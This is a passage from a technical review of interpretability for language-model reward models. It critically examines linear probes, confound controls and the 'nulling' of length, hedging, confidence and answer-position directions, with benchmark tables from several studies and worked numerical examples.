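| URM-LLaMA-3-8B | 85.0 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

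Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states, though no model does best on every quality. The complexity and verbosity scores are weak evidence, however. Very different reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity. In the training data, 87% of responses belong to the less complex class and 75% to the less verbose one, so the most likely explanation is that these classifiers give almost every response the more common label.

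The problem may extend to correctness. Probe accuracy is 74.5% for both RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B, and the six scores of a third model, UltraRM-13B, are almost the same as RM-Gemma-2B's in a different order. If 74.5% is the share of correct responses in the test set, the probe on Skywork's model did slightly worse than always guessing "correct". Its hidden states could still contain useful information about correctness, but judging this from accuracy requires the class shares. AUC would be easier to interpret, since a probe that gives every response the same score gets 0.5 whatever the class shares.

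MRMBench scores seem to predict how useful a reward model is for training. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, used each to train an assistant, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the reward model's average MRMBench score and the assistant's win rate against the model it started from. The correlation was 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. But the ten reward models come from only two base models and five amounts of training data, so almost any measure that improves with more data would correlate with these win rates.

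They also propose inference-time probing, which is meant to show which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular response. For each quality, they group labelled responses by class and compute a centroid c, the centre of each group's hidden states. For a new response they measure the distance

‖h − c‖

and treat a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. This doesn't follow. Distance depends on all directions in the hidden space, whereas the reward depends only on w·h. In the earlier toy model with w = (1, 0), long answers sit close to the centroid for long answers, yet length has no effect on the reward.

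The distances did help filter responses during reinforcement learning. When Huo and colleagues discarded any response more than 140 units from every centroid, the trained assistant's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%. A plausible explanation is that responses far from all the rated examples are unusual, and the reward model scores unusual responses less reliably. A comparison of different numbers of centroids fits this explanation. One centroid per quality gave a win rate of 63.0%, close to the 63.5% with two, even though a single centroid can't distinguish good from bad on that quality.

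### ArmoRM's labelled outputs

ArmoRM has linear probes built in, since each of its 19 labelled outputs is a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the labels are accurate, a developer could look at the outputs to see why a response got its reward.

A new probe fitted on h to predict whether an output's value is high or low will usually succeed whatever the output measures, because the output is already a linear function of h. High accuracy for the "safety" output therefore wouldn't show that the output tracks safety.

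A useful audit has to compare the outputs with ratings that were not used to train them. In ordinary preference data, the more helpful response is often also clearer, longer and better organised, or the labeller may have chosen it for some other reason. If the helpfulness output disagrees with the labeller, the output could be wrong, or the labeller could have been responding to other qualities that differ within the pair. Pairs with very different helpfulness ratings but nearly equal ratings on everything else give a cleaner test.

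Even then, the auditor should run the other outputs on the same pairs. If the safety output scores the more helpful response higher as often as the helpfulness output does, the two outputs don't measure separate qualities, despite their labels. This is plausible for ArmoRM, since most of its outputs correlated strongly with verbosity before its developers adjusted them.

### Few probes of correctness itself

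To find out whether a reward model encodes style separately from correctness, a researcher needs a direction for each. Researchers have published several probes for style but very few for correctness. MRMBench has one, with the problems described above, and the sycophancy test of Fein and colleagues comes close to being another. Nadaf observes that researchers have built interpretability tools almost entirely for generative models, and this is also true of correctness probes.

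*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states of a generative model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition maths problems. The classifier's input was the average hidden state over all tokens of a solution, reduced to 50 numbers. It distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning about 80% of the time at every layer. Several open reward models also start from Llama-3.1-8B, so they may well inherit some of this information.

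*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) probes a generative model that has been given a program to judge, a task closer to a reward model's. One of its methods would transfer easily to contrast pairs. The method subtracts the hidden state of a failing program from that of a passing one for each problem, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The subtraction cancels whatever the problem adds equally to both hidden states.

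A direction found this way may not apply to all subjects. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which truthfulness probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on tasks that required other skills. A correctness direction fitted to maths solutions would need testing on chat and code before being used as a general measure of content.

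The reward head also provides indirect evidence, because w is itself a linear readout. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a reported accuracy of 95.0% on RM-Bench comparisons between correct and incorrect answers in the same style, so w is a direction in its last hidden state that separates these pairs well. But w was trained to predict preferences in general, so this accuracy doesn't show how much of the separation comes from correctness and how much from other differences between the answers.

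### Controls

The most basic control is to fit a classifier to surface features alone, such as word count, and compare its AUC with the probe's. Correctness probes on the maths solutions of Fein and colleagues or on RM-Bench's chat answers would need this control, because correct and incorrect answers in those datasets differ somewhat in length even within a style.

Regressing length out of the hidden states goes a step further. For each entry hⱼ, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts it from the length ℓ, and then keeps only the part that the line doesn't predict:

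hⱼ′ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ·ℓ)

The values of aⱼ and bⱼ must come from the training data alone. A new probe fitted to h′ can't use any linear effect of length.

Di Cicco applied both controls to a probe that predicts, before Qwen3-4B writes any code, whether its solution will pass the tests. He used 444 programming problems and averaged the results over 50 random splits. In each split he chose the layer using only the training portion, because choosing it by held-out score would inflate the result.

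| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Prompt length partly predicts success, probably because longer problems tend to be harder, but it accounts for little of the probe's performance. With prompt length as the only input, three non-linear models did no better than logistic regression. However, the adjustment removes only linear effects from h and covers only the one feature Di Cicco chose.

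Regression can also remove too much. In Fein and colleagues' length pairs, length nearly determines the label, so regressing it out would remove the feature under study. If correct answers are usually longer because they include a necessary step, regressing out length will also remove some information about correctness.

A probe may also score well by memorising, and random labels control for this. Hewitt and Liang proposed such control tasks in 2019 for probes that classify words. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. If it scores nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model represents. For probes on whole responses, researchers more often shuffle the labels and refit the probe many times to see what scores could arise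 by chance.

Shuffling doesn't protect against a confounded dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a generative model, 250 problems of each of three kinds: deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and the result was significant at p < 0.0002 in 5,000 shuffles. But all the problems of each kind came from one dataset, so the probe could have recognised the dataset's subject matter, wording or number of answer options. A probe trained to name the dataset was also 100% accurate.

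When Sahoo and colleagues regressed dataset, number of options and response length out of the hidden states, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance for three classes. Each reasoning type corresponds to exactly one dataset, so regressing out dataset also removes any real trace of reasoning type. The drop therefore can't establish their conclusion that format explains all of the separation. It does show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence for separate reasoning modes. Other tests lend their interpretation some support. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time, and pushing its hidden states from one type towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions.

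Pairs for reward models can have the same weakness. In RewardHackBench's professional part, for example, a probe could separate hacked from gold responses by recognising GPT-5-mini's rewriting. Varying the source within each class avoids this problem. If source and class always occur together, no later adjustment can separate their effects.

### What a high AUC supports

A high AUC on new prompts supports only the claim that some weighted sum of the entries of h separates these two groups of responses. Calling that sum a "length direction" or a "correctness direction" also requires controls for whatever else differs between the groups, and ideally a test on pairs built in a different way.

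A probe's AUC does not measure how strongly the feature affects the reward, as the toy model with two reward heads showed. In Fein and colleagues' results, DeBERTa has the lowest AUC for length, 0.837, but lengthening the correct maths solutions raised its accuracy by 34 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B has an AUC of 0.999, and the same change lowered its accuracy by only 7.5 points.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Linear probes recovered features such as word length and punctuation density from every layer of every model, including one never trained for the task. Yet changing only how the system compared two texts, with the same data and base model, roughly quadrupled its retrieval performance. A reward model likewise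 starts from a language model that already encodes many features of style, so finding one of them in h doesn't mean that preference training put it there.

A feature can affect the reward even if a probe for it has an AUC near 0.5. It may shift the average hidden state by an amount that is small compared with the variation between prompts but still large enough to decide which of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward. If the average last-layer hidden state μ is exactly the same with and without the feature, the average reward is also the same, because it equals w·μ + b. Even then, the feature may raise the rewards of wrong answers and lower those of right ones.

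## Removing a style direction before the reward is computed

Nulling deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction for a feature such as length, then recomputes the reward. This tests whether the reward depends on that feature, which a probe can't show. Nulling can also repair the reward model, if the feature stops affecting the reward and correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues use it mainly for repair, which they call mechanistic reward shaping.

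### What nulling does to the reward

Let p be a style direction of length 1, such as the difference-of-means direction from short to long answers. The dot product p·h measures how far a hidden state extends along p. Nulling replaces h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The number α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, nothing is left along p. With α = 0.5, half of the component remains, and with α = 1.5, half remains but points the other way. Because the reward head is linear, the new reward is

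r′ = w·h′ + b = r − α(p·h)(p·w)

Here p·h varies between responses, while p·w is fixed for a given reward model and is the change in reward per unit along p. If p·w is zero, nulling p changes no rewards, even if p separates long and short answers perfectly.

For two responses to the same prompt, the margin changes as follows:

margin′ = margin − α(p·(h₁ − h₂))(p·w)

Responses with the same p·h get the same correction, so the margin between them doesn't change. The sign of p·w sets the direction of the correction, so the researcher doesn't choose it. If p·w is positive, the reward model gives longer answers more reward and nulling lowers their reward, while if p·w is negative, nulling raises it.

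The same result can be had without touching the hidden states. Rearranging the formula gives

r′ = (w − α(p·w)p)·h + b

so a developer can replace w once with w′ = w − α(p·w)p, save the model and run it as usual. Every response gets exactly the reward it would have got from nulling.

This equivalence also shows that nulling can do little, since it only produces another linear head on the same frozen network, with a different weight on movement along p. In the invented two-by-two grid, verbosity lowered the correct answer's reward by 0.8 and raised the incorrect answer's by 0.6. If verbosity moves both hidden states forwards along p, nulling raises both effects or lowers both, so it can't bring both −0.8 and +0.6 to zero.

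The equivalence holds only for the vector that enters the head. Suppose the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its root mean square. A stream of (3, 4) then becomes (0.85, 1.13). If the experimenter deletes the second coordinate before normalising, (3, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), so the first coordinate grows from 0.85 to 1.41 even though the edit removed only the second.

For ArmoRM, whose gate mixes 19 weight vectors in proportions that depend on the prompt, a developer can apply the formula for w′ to each vector. Nadaf's library provides these vectors as a matrix. Because the mixture is linear, this again gives the same reward as removing the style direction from h.

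### Zero is an arbitrary reference point

With α = 1, nulling sets p·h to zero, but ordinary plain answers may not be anywhere near zero. If they average 5 along p and verbose answers average 8, a nulled hidden state is unlike either. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, suggest moving the component to the average of the plain examples, μ₋:

h′ = h − (p·h)p + (p·μ₋)p

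This correction was developed for steering generative models, where a layer near the middle of the network was edited to control whether the model refuses a request. In one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, nulling produced gibberish without the correction and readable text with it.

At a linear reward head, the extra term adds the same constant, (p·μ₋)(p·w), to every reward. Margins don't change, so the correction makes no difference when the reward model is only used to rank responses. The correction would matter for an edit in a middle layer, because the later layers aren't linear. It also matters when comparing average rewards before and after nulling, since part of the shift comes from choosing zero as the reference point.

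### Removing several directions

Length and hedging directions may overlap, and subtracting each component separately would then remove the shared part twice. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation prevents this:

1. Scale the first direction to length 1 and call it p₁.
2. Take the second direction, d₂, and subtract its component along p₁, which leaves d₂ − (p₁·d₂)p₁. Scale this to length 1 and call it p₂.
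3. Treat each further direction in the same way, subtracting its components along all the directions already processed.
4. Replace h with h − (p₁·h)p₁ − (p₂·h)p₂ − …

If h = (1, 1) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), subtracting both components directly gives (−0.84, −0.12), which overshoots zero in both coordinates. Gram-Schmidt turns the second direction into (0, 1), and subtracting the components then gives (0, 0). The order of the directions makes no difference if α = 1 for all of them. But each added direction removes another dimension from h, along with any useful information the head was getting from it.

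### A clean direction and a contaminated one

Let the first coordinate of h stand for correctness and the second for verbosity, and let w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. A correct plain answer has h = (2, 0) and gets a reward of 2.0. An incorrect verbose answer has h = (1, 3) and gets a higher reward, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

Nulling p = (0, 1) turns the head into (1, 0). The correct answer keeps its 2.0 and the wrong one falls to 1.0.

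Suppose the verbose answers used to build the direction were also more often correct, giving p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p·w = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the edited head is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The table gives the rewards of all four kinds of answer.

| Answer | h | Original reward | After nulling (0, 1) | After nulling (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
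| Correct, verbose | (2, 3) | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Incorrect, plain | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Incorrect, verbose | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Removing the contaminated direction also fixes the original mistake, since 0.8 is higher than −0.5. But it reduces the margin between the correct and incorrect plain answers from 1.0 to 0.4, and the edited head penalises verbosity, so a correct verbose answer scores lower than an incorrect plain one. A researcher who tested only the original comparison would miss both problems and call the edit a success.

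A weaker edit works better here. With α = 0.625, removing the contaminated direction produces the head (0.625, 0), which gives verbosity zero weight and ranks the four answers in the same order as the clean direction does, but on a smaller scale. This is one reason to try several values of α instead of assuming that full removal is best.

### Length

Fein and colleagues tested nulling on five reward models. To null length, they computed p from the concise and verbose correct GSM8K solutions. The table shows the percentage of the time each version outscored the incorrect solution before and after nulling.

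| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

The same procedure raised the relative reward of verbose answers in the four newer models, which had been penalising them, and lowered it in DeBERTa. AllenAI-Llama-8B gained most, and the gap between its two accuracies shrank from 25.0 points to 6.4.

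Without the length direction, DeBERTa picked the correct solution less than half the time in either version, which confirms that its 83.7% came from a preference for length. Its accuracy fell so much after nulling only because that preference had inflated its score on this test.

Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed in the newer models. The correct and incorrect concise solutions are similar in length, so their corrections should nearly cancel. The stable accuracy also suggests that the direction doesn't carry much information about correctness, at least on these problems. If it did, removing it would have changed the reward margins between these solutions much more.

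The verbose results are harder to interpret because the test has no verbose incorrect solutions, so an edit that simply rewarded length would also raise the accuracy. The four newer models show no sign of such overcorrection, since they still score correct solutions above incorrect ones less often when the correct solution is verbose than when it is concise.

In Skywork-Llama-8B, nulling raised verbose accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and left a gap of 5.5 points. Removing a difference-of-means direction equalises the two groups' average rewards on the solutions used to build it, but this doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. The rewards of one group may be more spread out, and the averages may differ slightly on new problems.

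### Hedging

The hedging direction comes from the pairs with the fixed hedge. Before nulling, this hedge lowered accuracy for correct answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After nulling, the average penalty was −0.4 points, and individual models ranged from −3.6 to 1.8.

These are the detailed results for the newer models on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Preferred answer | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
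|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong over direct wrong | 5.6 → 57.2 | 0.7 → 60.2 | 3.3 → 65.8 | 1.8 → 52.1 |
| Hedged correct over direct wrong | 35.1 → 68.2 | 26.5 → 68.1 | 47.1 → 78.1 | 25.4 → 58.6 |
| Direct correct over hedged correct, where the model ranks the answers correctly | 99.9 → 73.3 | 100.0 → 59.9 | 100.0 → 73.6 | 100.0 → 66.8 |
| Direct correct over hedged correct, where it ranks them wrongly | 99.6 → 47.2 | 100.0 → 50.8 | 99.7 → 60.8 | 99.4 → 44.6 |

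Before the edit, these reward models scored direct answers above hedged ones almost regardless of which was correct. After it, they scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in most cases, which is the most useful improvement in the table.

The original models nearly always scored a direct correct answer above its hedged version, as intended. After the style direction is nulled, they score the hedged version higher in about 26% to 40% of cases on questions that they otherwise rank correctly. An assistant trained against such a reward model would have less incentive to answer directly when it knows the answer.

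The last two rows suggest that something useful remains after the blanket penalty is removed. The edited models favour directness more on questions they rank correctly than on those they get wrong. This holds for all four newer models on all four question sets, so it isn't specific to the maths problems. The pattern is possible because nulling removes only what hedging adds along a single direction, and any effect of hedging that depends on the question can remain in the other directions.

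To test the direction on other wording, Fein and colleagues applied it to RewardBench2, a benchmark that includes safety, reasoning and chat prompts, and collected 257 cases in which nulling changed the model's preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, without being shown which model preferred it. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a statistically significant difference (p = 9.3 × 10⁻⁶). The direction therefore responds to more than seven fixed words. But the difference is less than one point, and the ratings don't measure whether the extra uncertainty was warranted.

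### Stated confidence at different strengths

In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues used answers that state their confidence as low, medium or high. They nulled the confidence direction at three strengths and measured the Spearman rank correlation between stated confidence and correctness. A higher value means that stated confidence matches correctness more reliably.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
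|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in both Qwen models, and Skywork-Qwen-8B went from mediocre to the best of the five. In the two Llama models, full removal cut the correlation by more than half. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better with half the direction removed, but Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 0.003, well within its margin of error of 0.009.

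This resembles the contaminated direction in the worked example. The losses at α = 1 suggest that in the Llama models the confidence direction also contains information about when confidence is justified, since removing only an unhelpful preference for sounding sure shouldn't hurt. At α = 1.5, where the head's preference along p changes sign, little correlation remains in any model.

A developer therefore can't copy a value of α from one reward model to another. Choosing the best column for each row also makes the method look better than it would with a strength fixed in advance, so the developer needs to confirm the choice on new questions.

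### Answer position

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias towards certain answer positions by moving the correct answer through positions A to D and recording the accuracy at each. They built a direction for each position and combined the four with Gram-Schmidt.

DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points, and nulling cut this to 4.3. The newer models leaned towards the first option over the last, and nulling helped them much less. The standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 in AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 7.8 to 6.4 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. The changes in the other two weren't significant.

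The weak results for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B are surprising because removing one direction had left a probe close to chance at detecting position, yet nulling reduced the standard deviation only from 17.2 to 16.0. One possible explanation is that position affects how well the model recognises the correct answer. A fixed bonus for option A would lie along the position directions, and nulling could remove it. But if the model compares options less reliably when the right one comes late, the signal for correctness is weaker, and subtraction at the last layer will not restore it.

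Results were also mixed when the options appeared in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa's accuracy gap between the first and last positions fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points on GSM8K, and Skywork-Llama-8B's fell from 24.3 to 19.1. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap grew from 3.3 to 5.5.

### Accuracy on RewardBench2

Fixing one bias isn't worth much if the reward model gets worse at everything else. On RewardBench2, mean accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after Fein and colleagues nulled length, and was also 69.3% after they removed several biases together.

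They report that every edit passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points, meaning the data rule out a larger loss than that. The margin is generous, because by their own account it is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured average loss of 0.8 points is more reassuring than the test result.

On general prompts, nulling length left Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B practically unchanged but lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B from 79.8% to 77.9%. This was the largest drop among the newer models, of which AllenAI-Llama-8B had also gained the most on verbose maths solutions.

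Nulling also tended to narrow the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the hedging direction reduced it from 10.68 to 7.64, and in another Skywork model the gap fell from 20.22 to 5.23. Fein and colleagues see this narrowing as consistent with the removal of spurious correlations. It's weak evidence for that, because full nulling shortens the head whatever p represents:

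‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² − (p·w)²

A shorter head tends to give smaller margins, and removing a direction that carried only correctness would narrow the gap too.

Smaller margins don't affect accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher, but they can affect training. The usual training objective balances reward against a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. They recommend publishing the spread of rewards before and after an edit, because a change in the trained assistant could come from the new scale rather than from the edit's effect on the bias.

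### Why removing length bias raised the length correlation

Fein and colleagues pooled all the RewardBench2 responses and correlated reward with length. Nulling the length direction nearly eliminated the correlation in DeBERTa but raised it in the other four models, which looks like a failure.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
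| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |

They attribute this to developers overcorrecting for length bias when training newer reward models, which left a penalty on long answers. Nulling removes the penalty, so long answers gain reward and the correlation goes up.

The algebra supports part of this. The GSM8K results imply that p·w is negative in the newer models. Since p and w are fixed, nulling must raise the reward of any response with a larger p·h, whatever its subject. The higher correlations confirm that p·h still tracks length outside maths, but not that the long responses deserved the extra reward. The account of how the penalty arose is plausible, but these experiments can't test it because they measure only the finished models.

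It may seem contradictory that the newer models had positive correlations to begin with if they penalise length. Pooling can produce this. Imagine two prompts with two answers each:

| Answer | Words | Reward | Reward without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 500 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompt B, longer | 600 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

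Within each prompt, the longer answer loses 0.2 reward for its extra 100 words. Across all four answers, however, the Spearman correlation between length and reward is 0.60, because prompt B has both longer answers and higher rewards. Adding back 0.2 per 100 words removes the effect of length within each prompt, as intended, but raises the correlation across all four answers to 0.89.

Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original experiments, warn against relying on pooled length correlations when a reward model is used to choose between responses to one prompt. The rise from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama-8B therefore doesn't show that nulling failed. DeBERTa's drop to 0.067 doesn't prove that it worked either, though DeBERTa's maths results also suggest that it did.

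The explanation fits some models better than others. In best-of-N tests on chat prompts, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward before any edit was −0.061 for AllenAI-Llama-8B but between +0.065 and +0.134 for the three Skywork models. The Skywork models appear to penalise length in the maths test and mildly reward it in chat. A single direction with a single head can't correct both biases, because it moves the reward of long answers the same way everywhere. A direction built from maths solutions would make the chat bias slightly worse, to the extent that it also picks up length in chat.

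The accuracy figures are also consistent with overcorrection. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest rise in correlation among the newer models and the largest loss of accuracy on RewardBench2, at 1.9 points. Some of the reward that nulling returned to long answers probably went to worse answers. This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and the changes were small.

More scores from fixed test sets might not show whether an edit helps the trained assistant. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such scores can be identical for an edit that improves the assistant and one that harms it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Applied to length, their construction uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, and an edit that deletes length from the sum. If length and quality have a correlation of −0.5 in the responses of the assistant's starting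 model, so that longer responses tend to be worse, the edit raises the trained assistant's average quality by 1/(2β). If the correlation is +0.5, the edit lowers average quality by the same amount. The test set, the reward model and the edit are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is the same too.

The proof relies on test responses that don't come from the starting model. If they do come from that model, and β is known, a researcher can reweight them to estimate what training would produce, although this becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. Otherwise, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the edited reward model to select responses or train an assistant, with at least two starting models, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses.

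## How far style directions overlap with correctness and with the reward head

Nulling a style direction changes the reward only if that direction overlaps with the head's weight vector w, and it leaves correctness alone only if it doesn't also overlap with the correctness direction. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is their cosine similarity:

cos(p, w) = (p·w) / (‖p‖ ‖w‖)

A cosine of 1 means p and w point the same way, 0 means they are orthogonal, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Nulling a direction whose cosine with the head is 0.34 leaves the head with 94% of its original length.

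Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction from the same responses gives a fairer baseline for the cosine of 0.34 than random directions do. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, but real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. If all the differences between responses lay in a 100-dimensional space, unrelated directions in that space would have cosines of around 0.1 in magnitude.

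### What a cosine leaves out

The cosine between a reward head and a style shift depends on the coordinates in which the network stores the hidden state h. For example, a head w = (1, 1) and a style shift v = (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the second coordinate of every hidden state by 10 and divide the second weight by 10, every reward stays the same, but the cosine rises to 0.995. If we instead divide the coordinate by 10 and multiply the weight by 10, the cosine falls to 0.10.

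This problem arises in real models because the final normalisation usually ends by multiplying each entry by a learned gain. An analyst can count the gains as part of h or fold them into w, and the two choices give identical rewards but different cosines. The reward change w·v is the same either way, and dividing it by the standard deviation of rewards on a reference set also makes it comparable between models.

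A cosine also does not reflect how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the first coordinate of h is length and the second is correctness, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let w = (0, 1). The length direction has a cosine of 0 with w, so nulling it does not change the reward. But if longer answers in the data tend to be correct, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two coordinates, then length and reward also have a correlation of 0.8.

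To remove that correlation, a developer would need the head (−0.8, 1), which subtracts 0.8 reward per unit of length. Nulling ensures that extra length alone earns no reward, while decorrelation ensures that long answers score no higher than short ones on average, even when they are better. ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment is a form of decorrelation, since it sets correlations to zero on a reference dataset.

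For difference-of-means directions there is a further complication. If p runs from μ₋ to μ₊, the average hidden states without and with a feature, then at the input to the head

cos(p, w) = (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) / (‖w‖ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖)

Anyone who scored the same responses could calculate the numerator of this fraction without access to the model's internals. A positive cosine therefore means only that the responses with the feature earned more reward on average. If those responses were also better answers, the cosine includes the reward for being better.

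### Why the reward has no unique style share

Suppose the hidden states of two responses differ by d = (2, 1) and the reward head is w = (1, 0.5), so the reward margin is 2.5. The correctness direction is c = (1, 0) and the style direction is s = (0.6, 0.8). Nulling style first lowers the margin by (s·d)(s·w) = 2.0, so style appears to account for 80% of it. Nulling correctness first also lowers the margin by 2.0, which leaves only 0.5, or 20%, for style.

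Both calculations are right. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the effect of the part they share is attributed to whichever one the analyst removes first.

A third analyst could instead write d as 1.25c + 1.25s and give each feature half of the margin. This split would be right if c and s were exactly the shifts that correctness and style cause. But if the correct answers used to estimate c were also a little more polished, c already contains some style, and the split is wrong.

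The same thing happens in the RewardBench2 results of Fein and colleagues. The table shows how much each removal reduced the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, with the original gap in brackets.

| Directions removed | One Skywork model (20.22) | Skywork-Qwen-8B (10.68) | AllenAI-Llama-8B (2.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 8.36 | 3.74 | 0.05 |
| Hedging | 14.99 | 3.04 | −0.14 |
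| Length | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the three reductions | 23.73 | 7.39 | 0.23 |
| All three removed together | 15.22 | 5.16 | 0.27 |

In the first model, the separate reductions add up to more than the whole gap. Removing position alone cuts the gap by 8.36, but once hedging has been removed, removing both position and length cuts it by only another 0.23. The percentage of this model's reward that comes from answer position therefore depends on what else has already been removed.

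Removing the hedging direction alone eliminates 74% of that model's gap, so this direction must overlap substantially with both w and the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. But removing it changes the model's accuracy on RewardBench2 by only 0.1 percentage points, so the remaining directions are enough to rank the responses about as well.

Overlap also makes it harder to predict what a correction will do. Lamparth and colleagues argue that an assistant can replace one bias with another if the reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. They think sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to be coupled with a length correction.

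### Six concept directions in two reward models

Nadaf computed difference-of-means directions for six concepts and compared each with w. Nadaf also added multiples of each direction, from −2 to 2, to the hidden state and measured the change in reward per unit, which the paper calls the causal slope. "Skywork" here refers to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Skywork: slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
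|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Skywork's reward changed along a nearly straight line as more of the concept's direction was added. By default, the library computes each direction at the last layer and adds it back there, where only the final normalisation and the linear head follow. A small addition barely changes the normalisation's divisor, so even a random vector would produce a nearly straight line. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept as a linear direction, though Nadaf takes it as a strong sign.

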